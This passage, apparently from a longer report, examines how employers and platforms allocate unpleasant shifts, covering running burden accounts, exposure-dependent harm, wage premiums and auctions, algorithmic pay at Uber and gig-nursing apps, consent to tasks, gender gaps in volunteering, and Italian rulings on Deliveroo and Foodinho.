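A *running account* can correct for this by recording the burden each person has carried so far, which the program then uses in the next assignment. For example, the lexicographic version of the worst-off rule gives Ben the first week off. If the program adds each new shift to what people have already carried, Ben gets the clean-up in the second week and the weekend shift in the third.

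| Burden over three weeks | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the shift they mind least | 6 | 18 | 15 | 39 |
| Full rotation | 9 | 21 | 21 | 51 |
| Worst-off rule, each week separately | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Worst-off rule with a running account | 12 | 13 | 10 | 35 |

The account makes the burdens nearly equal, and their total is lower than under rotation. But Ana has 12 points, more than her fair share of 9, so an employer should use this method only if it trusts the points.

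*Railway crew planning with fairness over time* (Van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman, 2024) tested a running account in simulations with real NS data. Each guard had four limits: a maximum average working day, a minimum share of time on attractive trains, and maximum shares on double-deckers (which have a lot of stairs) and on trains with a high risk of aggressive passengers. Every day the program assigned the work to minimise a total penalty that depended on each guard's record.

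In an example from van Rossum's thesis, a guard has spent 55% of the time on double-deckers, against a limit of 50%, and 29% on trains with a high risk of aggression, against a limit of 30%. Each penalty weight is zero while a guard is well within the limit, starts to rise when the guard's share comes within a tenth of the limit, and rises faster beyond it. This guard's weights are 75 for double-deckers and 10 for high-risk trains. A working day that is 70% double-decker and 17% high-risk would incur a penalty of 75 × 0.70 + 10 × 0.17 = 54.2. The same day would incur no penalty for a colleague well within both limits, so the program tends to give it to the colleague.

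The simulations covered seven weeks in 2021 and three regions with 448 to 572 guards each. Averaged over the four limits, 95.2% of guards met a given limit, but only 82.8% met all four. The average was 86.7% when the program built the working days before deciding who got them, or 89.0% if it also capped the days half an hour shorter.

An earlier test on 219 guards in Utrecht gives a better idea of what the account itself contributes. In *Operational Railway Crew Scheduling with Equity Concerns* (2022), van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman ran the program with and without penalties. With penalties, 97% of guards were within the limit on working days, up from 72%, and 76% were within the limit on aggression, up from 65%.

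These results concern fairness within a region. The limit for high-risk work was 30% in the centre of the country and 20% in the east, so a guard in Amsterdam could do 50% more high-risk work than one in Zwolle and still count as fairly treated. The simulations also left out same-day disruptions and late requests for time off.

### Newcomers, absences and old debts

Suppose Dan joins the team after the three weeks in the table. If his account starts at zero, the program will give him more than his share of bad shifts until he catches up with work his colleagues did before he arrived. The employer can avoid this by starting his account at the team's average.

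Another solution is to record averages instead of totals, as the NS program does. A guard who is away for a month then doesn't have to make up the missed share of unpleasant work, which seems right for illness and parental leave. This is less fair if someone is regularly absent on the worst days. Averages are also unstable at first, since one bad day can put a newcomer over a limit. The few guards who broke three limits had all worked fewer than ten days.

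No formula can make up for a lack of staff. *Challenges arising for older workers from participating in a workplace intervention* describes a German workplace where sick leave and holidays left too little time to train people at new stations. Workers with a medical certificate were exempt from some tasks, so their colleagues spent unusually long periods at the same stations and rarely got the easier ones. Some of these colleagues thought this was unfair.

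Debts also need to expire. If they count for a very long time, an employer can justify a terrible month by promising a mild one later, even though later relief can't undo an injury. Van Rossum suggests counting only the work of recent months. An employer could instead shrink every balance by 10% a week, so that a 10-point shift counts as 4.8 points after seven weeks. Under either method, a Christmas shift would count for little or nothing by the following Christmas, so rare and unpopular shifts need a separate record that lasts until they come round again.

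### How harm grows with exposure

Sharing a hazard can change the total harm as well as who suffers it. Suppose a dangerous job takes four hours, and one person can do all of it or four people can do an hour each. How sharing affects the total depends on how each person's harm grows with the number of hours they work, t.

| Harm to each person exposed | One person, four hours | Four people, one hour each |
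|---|---|---|
| t² | 16 | 4 |
| t | 4 | 4 |
| t + 2 | 6 | 12 |

If each person's harm grows with the square of the hours they work, sharing the work equally among four people cuts the total harm by three quarters. If harm is proportional to hours, sharing only changes who bears it. If each person exposed also runs a fixed risk, such as from learning to use an unfamiliar machine, sharing can double the harm. When harm grows with the square of the hours and there is also a fixed risk, it's best to share the work among a limited number of people. For example, if each person who works t hours suffers harm of t² + 1, four hours of work causes a total harm of 17 when one person does it, 8 when four people share it equally, and 10 when eight do.

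**Lifting.** Lifting injuries can build up from many small injuries to muscles, tendons and discs. According to *A Promising Wearable Solution for the Practical and Accurate Monitoring*, the damage depends on the load and the number of repetitions. If tissue never recovered and damage were proportional to the number of lifts, dividing the lifts differently among workers would not change the total damage. But *More Hype Than Substance*, a meta-analysis of rotation, explains that repetitive work gives the affected part of the body little chance to recover. This favours switching between tasks that strain different parts of the body. Moving someone from one heavy lifting job to another would do much less.

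The evidence that rotation prevents injuries is mixed. In Amazon's trial in Washington State, musculoskeletal disorders halved, and some reviews find weak benefits. However, *Assessing the efficacy of a job rotation* calls the evidence weak or inconclusive and cites recent work suggesting that rotation can increase the overall risk of injury. This may be because rotation moves people from light jobs into the heaviest ones. A 2015 review found 16 studies of rotation and musculoskeletal complaints, but none had measured how much rotation varied the strain on workers. Without that measurement, a trial in which rotation failed may show only that the tasks were too similar.

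Planning software can make rotation look better than it is. *A Game-Theory Method to Design Job Rotation Schedules to Prevent Musculoskeletal Disorders* calculates each worker's fatigue from a job's risk level and the time spent on it, and finds that rotation evens out fatigue among workers. This calculation shows how the risk is shared but doesn't measure injuries.

**Night shifts.** Kim, Jang and colleagues (*Data‐Driven Scheduling Strategies to Minimize Fatigue in Rotating Night‐Shift Nurses*, 2026) tracked the sleep of 273 Korean nurses for two weeks and used a mathematical model to estimate fatigue, meaning the hours in which someone needs sleep but can't get it. The model predicts 0.4 hours of fatigue for three day shifts in a row, 9.3 hours with one night at the end, 19.4 with two nights, and 25.0 with three.

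Fatigue therefore doesn't grow with the square of the number of nights. The first night adds about 9 hours, the second 10 and the third only 6. If three nurses work one night each, their fatigue totals 28.0 hours, which is 9% more than the 25.8 hours when one nurse works all three nights and the others work days.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommend limiting consecutive nights, and they are probably right. A nurse with 25 hours of fatigue is likely to be much more dangerous to herself and her patients than one with 9. If the danger grew with the square of those hours, sharing the nights would cut it by more than half. This comparison is rough because none of the 15 sequences in the model has a nurse going from a night straight back to days. Sharing may lead to that, since a ward needs somebody every night, and the study found that gaps of less than 11 hours between shifts increase fatigue.

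Safety rules for radiation assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, so spreading the same total dose over more people doesn't reduce the expected number of cancers. The EU's usual limit of 20 millisieverts a year protects each worker. Employers must also keep doses, and the number of people exposed, as low as they reasonably can.

Suppose a repair involves a total dose of 40 millisieverts, split evenly among the workers, and each worker receives 1 more on the way in and out. One worker would receive 41 and two would receive 21 each, both over the limit. Three would receive about 14 each, for a total of 43, while ten would receive 5 each, for a total of 50. If the employer wants the smallest total dose that keeps everyone within the limit, it should send three. Sending ten would look fairer but do more harm.

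### Sharing hard work between occupations

A rotation covers only the people on its list. A program that shares night shifts evenly among nurses never assigns a surgeon to mop the floor, because the hospital has made mopping a separate job. Some philosophers think this division between jobs is itself unfair.

In 1983, the political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished hard work that people seek out, such as writing a book, from harsh work that nobody with a decent alternative would choose. Harsh work often comes with poverty, danger and disrespect. Walzer favoured a partial, symbolic sharing of it that would break the link between dirty work and disrespect. He didn't want everyone to share all of it, because that would take extraordinary state control and interfere with other work.

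*Contributive justice and meaningful work* (Sayer, 2008) describes Paul Gomberg's 2007 argument that fair competition for good jobs isn't enough if there are too few of them. If 100 people compete for 40 interesting jobs, 60 will end up with routine work however hard they all try. Gomberg would therefore share out both the complex and the routine work. Sayer adds James Murphy's point that even if efficiency requires dividing work into separate tasks, it doesn't follow that each worker should do only one of them.

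Sharing routine work may also reduce the total harm it does. Murphy cites research in which people with complex jobs gained mental ability over ten years, while those with simple, repetitive jobs lost some. If the damage comes from doing little else for years, a day of routine work each month would do hardly any.

The main objection to rotation is that specialists are more productive. Rotation takes time, training more people costs money, and a doctor can't see patients while doing laundry. Sayer accepts part of this, since a lecturer could clean one day a month but a cleaner couldn't teach Greek literature without years of study.

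Kandiyali's *Sharing Burdensome Work* defends a compulsory service, modelled on military service, in which all citizens would do some of society's burdensome work. He argues that little skill would go to waste because much of this work is easy to learn, and that hospitals could hire more doctors to cover the lost time. If doctors who now work 46 weeks a year spent two of them cleaning, hospitals would need about 5% more doctors. A rich country could afford this in the long run, but it would not help a rural hospital that can't fill its posts today.

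An employer can share out unpleasant work on a smaller scale without conscripting anyone. Sayer's university made lecturers empty their own bins, and he didn't mind as long as his colleagues had to do it too. Small, safe tasks that need little training are the best to share. But sharing can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Kandiyali warns that his scheme would make more people available for burdensome work, which would probably lower the wages of those who already do it for a living.

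## Paying people to take unpleasant work

In worrying about wages, Kandiyali assumes that people who do unpleasant work get something in return. Instead of sharing out the night shifts, an employer can offer more money for them and see who wants them.

### Why unpleasant jobs should pay more, and often don't

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that wages vary with how hard, dirty or dishonourable a job is. A coal miner could earn more in eight hours than a blacksmith in twelve, although the smith had a skilled trade, because the miner's work was dirtier, more dangerous and underground. Economists call the extra pay a *compensating differential*. If two jobs need the same skills and pay the same, people leave the worse one until its employer raises the pay.

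An employer only has to raise the premium for unpleasant work enough to attract the last person it needs. If it needs one night worker and finds someone who hardly minds working nights, a small premium will do, even if most people would want four times as much. So a low premium can mean that the people who mind the work least are doing it. John Stuart Mill gave a bleaker explanation in 1848, writing that the most exhausting and repulsive jobs were nearly always the worst paid because the people who did them had no choice.

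Economists who compare pay across jobs often find that unpleasant work pays little or no premium. Part of the reason is statistical, because people who can earn a lot give up some pay for better conditions. A lawyer still has both a higher salary and a cleaner workplace than a refuse collector, so if a comparison doesn't account for earning power, dirty work will appear to lower pay. But some of the shortfall is real. In *The Pervasive Absence of Compensating Differentials* (2009), Bonhomme and Jolivet used job moves in several European countries to estimate what workers value. They found that workers cared a good deal about conditions such as job security, but that wages hardly made up for the lack of them. Changing jobs is slow and difficult, so an employer with bad conditions can keep its staff without paying them extra.

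More recent work finds that compensation exists but is unevenly spread. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, offered applicants for US call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and hours. The average applicant would give up 20% of their pay to avoid having the employer set their schedule at a week's notice. Sorkin (2018), in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, studied Americans who moved to lower-paying firms and estimated that compensating differentials explain over half of the variation in earnings that comes from differences between firms. But Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, found that counting working conditions as part of pay often makes inequality larger, because many people with low wages also have bad conditions.

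Britain's National Health Service pays most nurses 30% extra for weekday nights, while the survey by Dall'Ora and colleagues implies that the average nurse would want about 42% more to work only nights. If the survey is roughly right, this standard premium may be enough for volunteers, but it undercompensates an average nurse who is assigned to nights.

### One assignment at two prices

A person's *reservation wage* for a task is the lowest pay they would accept to do it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara would each want €10 for every point of burden.

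| | Night | Weekend | Clean-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's reservation wage | €20 | €30 | €40 | €90 |
| Next-lowest reservation wage | €80 (Ben) | €60 (Ben) | €50 (Cara) | €190 |

If the employer pays what the next-cheapest worker would need for each shift, Ana takes all three and earns €190, €100 more than she needed. If software has worked out her reservation wages and the employer pays her exactly that, she takes the same shifts for €90. The total burden is 9 points either way, but in the second case the employer keeps the €100.

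An employer can arrive at the €190 without knowing anyone's points by asking for sealed bids on each shift, giving the shift to the lowest bidder, and paying that person the second-lowest bid. Ana's bid then affects whether she gets the shift but not what she earns from it. If she asks for €85 for the night, Ben gets the shift and she misses a gain of €60. If she asks for €5, she still gets €80. This removes the reason to exaggerate, at least when burdens add up and the three of them don't agree on their bids beforehand. An auction that pays Ana her own bid gives her a reason to guess Ben's and ask for slightly less. If software learns her limit from the offers she accepts, she has a reason to turn down shifts she would be willing to work.

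When pay rises with burden, the employer also has a reason to make the work less unpleasant. If better equipment made the clean-up two points easier for everyone, the auction price for doing it would fall from €50 to €30. A program that minimises the wage bill, like the supermarket's, would find the roster with the smallest total burden even if nobody entered any burden points.

All this depends on a euro mattering equally to everyone. Suppose Ben is behind on his rent and would work for €2 a point. His reservation wages fall to €16, €12 and €14, so he wins all three auctions and earns €90, the sum of Ana's bids. The employer saves €100, but the total burden rises from 9 points to 21. Ben has bid honestly and is better off than he would be without the work, but he won the shifts because he needs the money most, not because he minds them least.

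### Time off and labour credits

Employers can offer shorter hours instead of higher pay. In Edward Bellamy's 1888 novel *Looking Backward*, everyone receives the same income, and the state sets long days for pleasant trades and very short ones for miners. If nobody there would do a job even for ten minutes a day, it would stay undone.

B. F. Skinner developed the idea in *Walden Two* (1948). Each member of his fictional community owes 1,200 labour credits a year, or about four per working day. Cleaning sewers earns 1.5 credits an hour, so a sewer cleaner finishes the day's work in about two hours and forty minutes. Work in the flower gardens earns 0.1 credits an hour. The planners adjust these values according to how many people want each job.

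This works much like an auction, except that everyone owes the same number of credits and gets the same food and housing, so nobody has to clean the sewers to pay rent. Whoever takes that job probably does mind it less than the others would, and they keep the time they save.

Readers of the novel founded the Twin Oaks community in Virginia in 1967 and tried the system. For some years they gave more credits for jobs that members wanted to avoid. They later dropped the differences, and an hour of any work there now earns one credit.

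In France, employees whose exposure to night work, noise or certain other hazards exceeds a legal threshold collect points, which they can exchange for training, shorter hours at full pay or earlier retirement. In 2017 the government took heavy loads, awkward postures, vibration and chemicals off the list after employers complained that recording each person's exposure was unworkable. Workers therefore earn no points for the hazards that are hardest to measure, even though some of them do the most damage to people's backs.

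Time off has an advantage over cash for work that wears people down, because it reduces their exposure, whereas extra pay can encourage them to take on more of the work. But someone has to cover the hours they take off. If each eight-hour night shift earns two hours off, every four shifts leave another eight hours to cover.

### Payments that remove envy

Money can also make an assignment pass the envy test when it would otherwise fail. If Ana does all three shifts and her colleagues get neither work nor extra pay, she stops envying them once she receives €90. Ben and Cara would start to envy her only if she received more than €210, the amount either of them would need to make up for doing the three shifts. Payments of €90 and €190 therefore both pass. The test can show that Ana has received enough to make up for the work, but it doesn't settle who should get the €100 difference between those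 payments.

Three flatmates could do the same thing without an employer. If Ben and Cara each paid Ana €30 to do the work, she would take on a burden worth €90 and receive €60. All three would then be €30 worse off, and nobody would want to change places. Nobody would want to change places at any higher payment up to €70 each, either.

With some rosters, no set of payments can stop people from preferring someone else's shift and pay. Suppose Ana works the clean-up shift and Ben works the night shift. Ana minds her shift €20 more than Ben's, so she needs at least €20 more than he gets. Ben minds his shift €10 more than hers, so he needs at least €10 more than she gets. No payments can satisfy both unless they trade shifts first.

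The payments needn't be large. *Fair Division with Indivisible Goods, Chores, and Cake* cites a 2026 result by Lu and colleagues, which implies that there is always an envy-free solution in which nobody receives more than the value of the largest single burden. Here that limit is €90, Cara's figure for the night shift. The payments may exceed it if the assignment must also be envy-free up to one task before any money changes hands. Like the auction, this result depends on the assumption that a euro is worth the same to everybody.

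### Bidding for nursing shifts

Some US nurses already bid for their shifts. Nurses and nursing assistants use apps such as ShiftKey and Clipboard Health to pick up single shifts at hospitals and nursing homes. In *Uber for Nursing*, Wells and Spilda (2024) interviewed 29 of these workers and found that they pay fees to bid and win shifts by asking for a lower hourly rate than other bidders. The Roosevelt Institute, which published the research, describes a ShiftKey worker, Ashley, who states the lowest rate she would accept and then keeps lowering it until it is well below a living wage.

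This is close to the auction that pays people their own bid. A nurse who can't see her competitors' limits has to guess how low to bid, and one with bills due on Friday will go lower. ShiftMed, a rival company, openly advertises that its software can "route labor needs to the lowest-cost workforce", an objective that leaves out who minds the shift least.

In return, the apps promise nurses control over their hours, and the shift workers in Mas and Pallais's experiment would have paid a lot to avoid schedules imposed at short notice. Wells and Spilda reply that a cancelled shift lowers a worker's rating, so nurses have only partial control. Their interviews with 29 people are good evidence of how bidding works, but the sample is too small to show how much bidding lowers pay on average. The AI Now Institute's *Primer on Gig Nursing* (2026) acknowledges that the effects of such scheduling software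 on health care are largely unknown.

A follow-up published in April 2026, AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (2026), examines the platforms' campaigns in state legislatures and describes them as a threat to pay and conditions across the profession. Clipboard Health and ShiftKey did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2026).

### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pricing

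The data on pay at Uber are much better. Until 2023, a British passenger's fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept 25%. That year it introduced "dynamic pricing", starting in London in February. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on place, time, the likelihood of cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares the years before and after the change, using the records of 258 drivers, which cover more than 1.5 million trips since 2016. The drivers had obtained these records from Uber under data protection law. All amounts are before costs such as fuel and insurance.

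| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only pick-ups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

Adjusted for inflation, drivers' hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't. Dividing one hourly rate by the other suggests that drivers spent about 40% of their time waiting before the change and 47% after it, so most of the fall came from longer waits. Drivers blamed the waits on Uber's recruitment of thousands of new drivers, which would have lowered hourly pay under the old formula too.

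Uber's share of the fare now varies widely. It still averages 25%, but on some trips Uber takes more than half, and on others it pays the driver more than the passenger paid. Uber tends to take a larger share of expensive trips, and drivers earn less per minute on them. That's hard to reconcile with the idea that dynamic pay rewards people for difficult work, although an expensive trip isn't necessarily an unpleasant one.

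Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Binns and colleagues say this drop is larger than the drop for all drivers, but in their figures it is smaller, perhaps because they adjusted only one pair of averages for inflation.

Pay also became harder to predict, at least for a while. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average did, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. Drivers could no longer rely on what they knew about which trips were worth taking, though they could probably learn the new patterns if Uber left the system alone.

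The OECD's *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025) treats the harm as a direct result of the algorithm. Binns and colleagues are more careful because they can't isolate the algorithm's effect on hourly pay from simultaneous changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. The drivers were also volunteers recruited through Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that may attract people who already had a grievance.

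In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". It added that drivers see what a trip pays before accepting it, and that its average share has been stable for years. The study's mean supports the last point, but most drivers could be doing worse even if the average is stable.

### When software sets a different rate for each worker

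Dynamic pay can vary with the trip or with the person. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal draws on years of fieldwork among ride-hailing drivers in California to argue that companies use data on individual workers to pay them different hourly amounts for broadly similar work. Some drivers compared the job to gambling. Dubal wants the practice banned, because telling workers how the system works would not stop it from paying them unequally. Her fieldwork is good evidence of how unpredictable pay affects people, but it can't establish that a given driver got a low offer because of offers the driver had accepted before.

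In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange filed a claim in Amsterdam against Uber, covering about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK. According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, drivers say that Uber has offered different people different rates for the same job. They also say it offers less for the return leg of a long trip because it calculates that a driver won't want to come home empty.

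Uber denies adjusting offers to a driver's behaviour or history of accepting trips. It says dynamic pricing lets it pay more for less attractive trips, which is like paying €80 for a night shift because nights are bad. The drivers say Uber is doing the equivalent of paying Ana €20 because she would accept it. Comparing the offers made to several drivers for the same trip at the same moment could show who is right. The return trip would still be a difficult case, because even a price based only on a driver's location can exploit her wish to go home.

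Lawmakers made several attempts to regulate such pay in 2026. Colorado's legislature passed a bill to prohibit employers from using algorithms to set individual wages based on data from observing workers or drawing inferences about them. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), employers could still have varied pay by seniority or task if they disclosed the data they used. The bill would have allowed a night premium but not a lower rate for Ana based on her past choices. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered nurses' bidding apps, because bids that workers enter themselves might have fallen outside its definition.

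On 2 June, Governor Jared Polis vetoed a Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices and wages. In his veto letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026), he objected that the bill would also punish lower prices. EPIC replies in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. Their disagreement is mostly about what shoppers pay, not wages. A bill in the New York State Senate covers only wages. Partington's *Dynamic pay on platforms such as Uber should be banned, says TUC* (2026) reports that Britain's Trades Union Congress has called for a ban on dynamic pay.

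The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a treaty adopted on 12 June, requires platforms to give workers clear information about their pay and to tell them about automated systems that affect their work. It guarantees employees any existing minimum wage, but governments need only consider extending it to the self-employed. It doesn't restrict how algorithms set pay rates. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it can't take effect before June 2027.

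### When pay makes an assignment fair

A deal can benefit both sides and still exploit one of them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), suggests comparing the price with the price in a competitive market, where neither side can take advantage of the other's special weakness. By that standard, software that pays Ana €90 exploits her, because she would have earned €190 in a competitive market.

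The standard doesn't work as well for Ben. He received the competitive price for his three shifts, but the result still seems wrong because he took on 21 points of burden that a colleague would have felt as 9. He bid because of his debt, which the employer may have had nothing to do with. Forbidding him to bid would spare him the shifts but leave him without the rent money. It would be better to pay him enough for his ordinary work that he could afford to refuse the extra shifts, and then see whether he still wants them.

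An employer can attach the premium to the task, so that the night shift pays €80 whoever works it and a worker's debts can't push the price down. Several people may then want the shift, so the employer still needs a way to choose among them, such as taking turns. Safety limits should apply however high the premium is, because the people most willing to give up a rest period for money are often those who need it most.

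The employer can also check whether its premiums attract people who mind the bad shifts less. If the people who take most of those shifts rate them as less unpleasant than their colleagues do, the premiums are probably working as Smith expected. If they rate the shifts as just as unpleasant and have lower basic pay, Mill's explanation fits better.

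## Volunteering, refusing and what counts as consent

If Ana volunteers for the night shift, her employer has a good justification for giving it to her. The justification is weaker if she didn't know what the shift involved, or if she expected to lose hours for saying no. A program that offers shifts and records the replies would record an acceptance in all three cases.

### When a yes counts as consent

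A worker's yes should meet four conditions before it counts as consent to a task. She must know what the task involves, at least well enough that learning the rest wouldn't change her answer. She needs a real alternative, meaning another option she can afford to take, which Ben lacked when he bid for all three shifts because he was behind on his rent. Refusing must carry no penalty. And nobody may have manipulated her, for example by telling her falsely that all her colleagues have already refused. (This last condition becomes harder to check if software can tailor its appeals to each worker.)

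It can be hard to tell a penalty from a missed reward. One test is to compare a worker who refuses with one whom nobody asked. If Ana turns down a night shift and misses an €80 premium, she is no worse off than if the employer had never offered her the shift. If refusing also moves her down the queue for next week's day shifts, she is worse off, so this is a penalty even if the employer calls it a ranking.

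People can consent to a job, to a rule for assigning tasks, or to a single task. A nurse whose contract mentions nights has agreed to work some nights, but not every night that her colleagues avoid. If Ana, Ben and Cara agree to draw lots for the clean-up and Ben loses, he should do it even if he would now rather not, because the others took the same risk. Agreeing to a rule can therefore count as agreeing to each task it assigns, which is useful when nobody wants the task. But people have to know the rule, so they can't agree to a ranking if their employer keeps secret how it works.

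### Who volunteers and who gets asked

Every year a large public university in the United States emails its faculty to ask for volunteers for faculty senate committees, which help a career less than research does. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues analysed the replies for 2012–13, when the email went to 3,271 people, in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (2017). Seven percent of the women volunteered, compared with 2.6% of the men. Women made up about a quarter of the faculty but 37.5% of the committee members.

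To rule out the possibility that the women simply liked committees more, Babcock and colleagues designed a task that consisted only of clicking a button. Groups of three students had two minutes to find a volunteer to click it. If nobody did, each student got $1. If one did, that student got $1.25 and the other two got $2. Everyone therefore wanted someone to volunteer, but preferred that it be somebody else. Two thirds of the clicks came in the last two seconds. Over ten rounds with 150 students, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

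The gap disappeared when 117 other students played in all-male or all-female sessions. Men and women both volunteered about 2.7 times on average, and about 80% of groups found a volunteer in both kinds of session. If women had volunteered more because they were kinder or more cautious, the all-female groups should have done better. Babcock and colleagues conclude that expectations cause the gap. In a mixed group, both sexes expect a woman to volunteer, so the men wait and a woman steps in.

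A third experiment, with 80 students, added a person who looked at photographs of the three group members and asked one of them to volunteer. This person earned more if anybody volunteered, so they had reason to ask whoever seemed most likely to agree. In mixed groups, each woman had a 39% chance of being asked and each man had a 27% chance. Male and female requesters behaved much the same. Women agreed to 76% of requests and men to 51%. When someone else was asked, men and women each volunteered 14% of the time.

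The weakest part of the explanation is that students expected a much smaller gap than the real one. When Babcock and colleagues asked other students to predict who had volunteered in the first experiment, they rated women only about 2 percentage points more likely to do so than men, while the real gap was 11 points. The scoring method may have encouraged cautious guesses, but something else may also contribute to the gap. Generosity probably doesn't, since women were no more generous than men in a separate test with similar payoffs. Most of the students were 18 or 19 and played for a dollar or two, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold in a hospital, though the faculty data suggest that women would still volunteer more than men.

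### Software that learns who says yes

A scheduler that asks people one at a time to fill shifts can save effort by starting with whoever is most likely to agree. Suppose it asks the second person only if the first refuses, and that Ana accepts 76% of requests and Ben 51%, the rates for women and men in the third experiment.

| Who gets the first request | Shifts Ana does | Shifts Ben does | Shifts both refuse | Requests per shift |
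|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, at random | 57% | 32% | 12% | 1.37 |
| Always Ana | 76% | 12% | 12% | 1.24 |

Ana is one and a half times as likely as Ben to accept, but she does six times as many shifts when the program always sends her the first request. The employer gains very little from this, because the program fills the same number of shifts either way and sends only one fewer request for every eight shifts.

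The imbalance could also grow. The men in the experiments volunteered more when there was no woman to rely on, so how often a person accepts depends partly on what colleagues do. If Ben notices that Ana usually takes the shift, he may start refusing more often, which will then seem to justify asking her first.

Deleting names and sex from the data wouldn't solve this problem, because the program needs only the record of past answers. A language model asked to choose someone to take the minutes could produce a similar pattern from names alone, if its training data reflect an expectation that women will agree. An employer can test for this by swapping the names in otherwise identical requests.

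The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability* advises managers to assign such tasks instead of relying on volunteers. Asking people in random order helps less, because Ana would still do nearly twice as many shifts as Ben. An employer who wants to keep asking could keep a record of the tasks each person accepts and stop asking Ana once she has done more than Ben.

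### How apps shape a driver's refusal

Ride-hailing drivers can refuse work far more often than most employees. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, the management scholar Lindsey Cameron explains that a driver may complete a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the software more than a hundred times. Drivers make what she calls small but real choices about whether to take a ride, which route to follow and whether to rate the passenger.

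Cameron's (2024) fieldwork for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* found that drivers deal with a ride-hailing app in two opposite ways. Some follow its suggestions closely, hoping to be rewarded. Others try to manipulate it by switching it off and on, moving to busier areas, or declining several rides in a row to push up the price. Cameron argues that both produce consent, which she defines as enthusiastic cooperation with the company's rules. Even the drivers who try to manipulate the app stay online, which is one of the company's main aims.

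A worker can consent in this sense even when none of the four conditions above is met. A driver can enjoy outwitting an app without knowing how it ranks her or how a refusal will count against her. Cameron uses the term "good bad job" for work whose attractions hide its structural problems. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) describes a similar gap between the platforms' talk of entrepreneurship and what workers experience.

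Most of the app workers Cameron has talked to enjoy the work or at least prefer it to their alternatives. Treating this as a mistake would be condescending. A worker whose manager has changed her hours at a week's notice has good reason to value an app she can switch off. Her preference is evidence that she consents to the job, but much weaker evidence that she consents to any particular trip.

Hiding a trip's destination until the driver accepts can weaken her consent to it. Suppose half of all trips leave her €10 better off, and the other half end so far from anywhere busy that they leave her €4 worse off. If she can see the destination, she takes the good trips and refuses the bad ones. If she can't, the average trip is still worth €3 to her, so she accepts them all. Her acceptance rate rises from 50% to 100%, and a program that treats acceptance as willingness would record her as not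 minding the bad trips. Even when the destination is shown, a timer of a few seconds can have the same effect if it leaves her too little time to work out the journey home.

Acceptance targets also penalize refusal. Tech Policy Press' *The Flexibility Trap* describes platforms that suspend some accounts and reward other workers with priority access to high-demand customers. If an app reserved its best work for drivers who accept at least 85% of offers, this driver would have to take 70% of the bad trips to qualify, even if the app showed every destination.

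### Deliveroo's ranking and the reason for an absence

Italian law forbids delivery platforms from excluding self-employed riders, or giving them less work, because they turned down a job. But the best-known Italian case about the consequences of not working relied on discrimination law.

Until November 2020, Deliveroo riders booked shifts each week in three groups, at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. Riders with the best scores went first and could take any shift, while the last group chose from what was left (Purificato, 2021, *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*). The score had two parts, reliability and participation in the busiest hours, which were 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Reliability fell if a rider booked a shift and failed to log in within its first 15 minutes. Riders could protect their score by cancelling at least 24 hours ahead.

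Three local trade unions sued because the system took no account of why a rider was absent. Riders who were on strike lost points just like riders who didn't bother to turn up, and the unions made the same complaint about illness and childcare. In December 2020 the Court of Bologna ruled that this was indirect discrimination, because a neutral rule put riders who joined strikes at a particular disadvantage. The court held that the law's protection of beliefs covers trade union activity. It awarded the unions €50,000 in damages, according to the International Organisation of Employers' *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company*.

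Deliveroo replied that riders could cancel until the shift began without harming their statistics, and that a striking rider could log in and make no deliveries. The judge found that the company's own contract and website contradicted the first claim. The second would have required riders to travel to the work area to log in, an odd requirement for someone on strike. Deliveroo could have shown the court how the algorithm worked, but it didn't. A witness also said that the company could prevent a loss of points after an accident between consecutive shifts or a fault in the system, so it was able to take reasons into account and had chosen which ones counted.

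The ruling doesn't require a platform to ignore absences. A rider who books a Saturday evening shift and doesn't show up leaves customers waiting and may have kept a colleague from working. A platform could leave absences for strikes, illness and emergencies out of its score and still count the rest, but riders would then have to tell the company more about their private lives.

### Foodinho's penalties for refusing

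Foodinho, which runs Glovo's deliveries in Italy, used a similar ranking. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined it €2.6 million, partly because riders had no adequate way to contest automated decisions or have a person review them (Garante Privacy, *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*). JD Supra reports that the authority also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million that year and found that it wasn't transparent enough about how it assigned orders and shifts.

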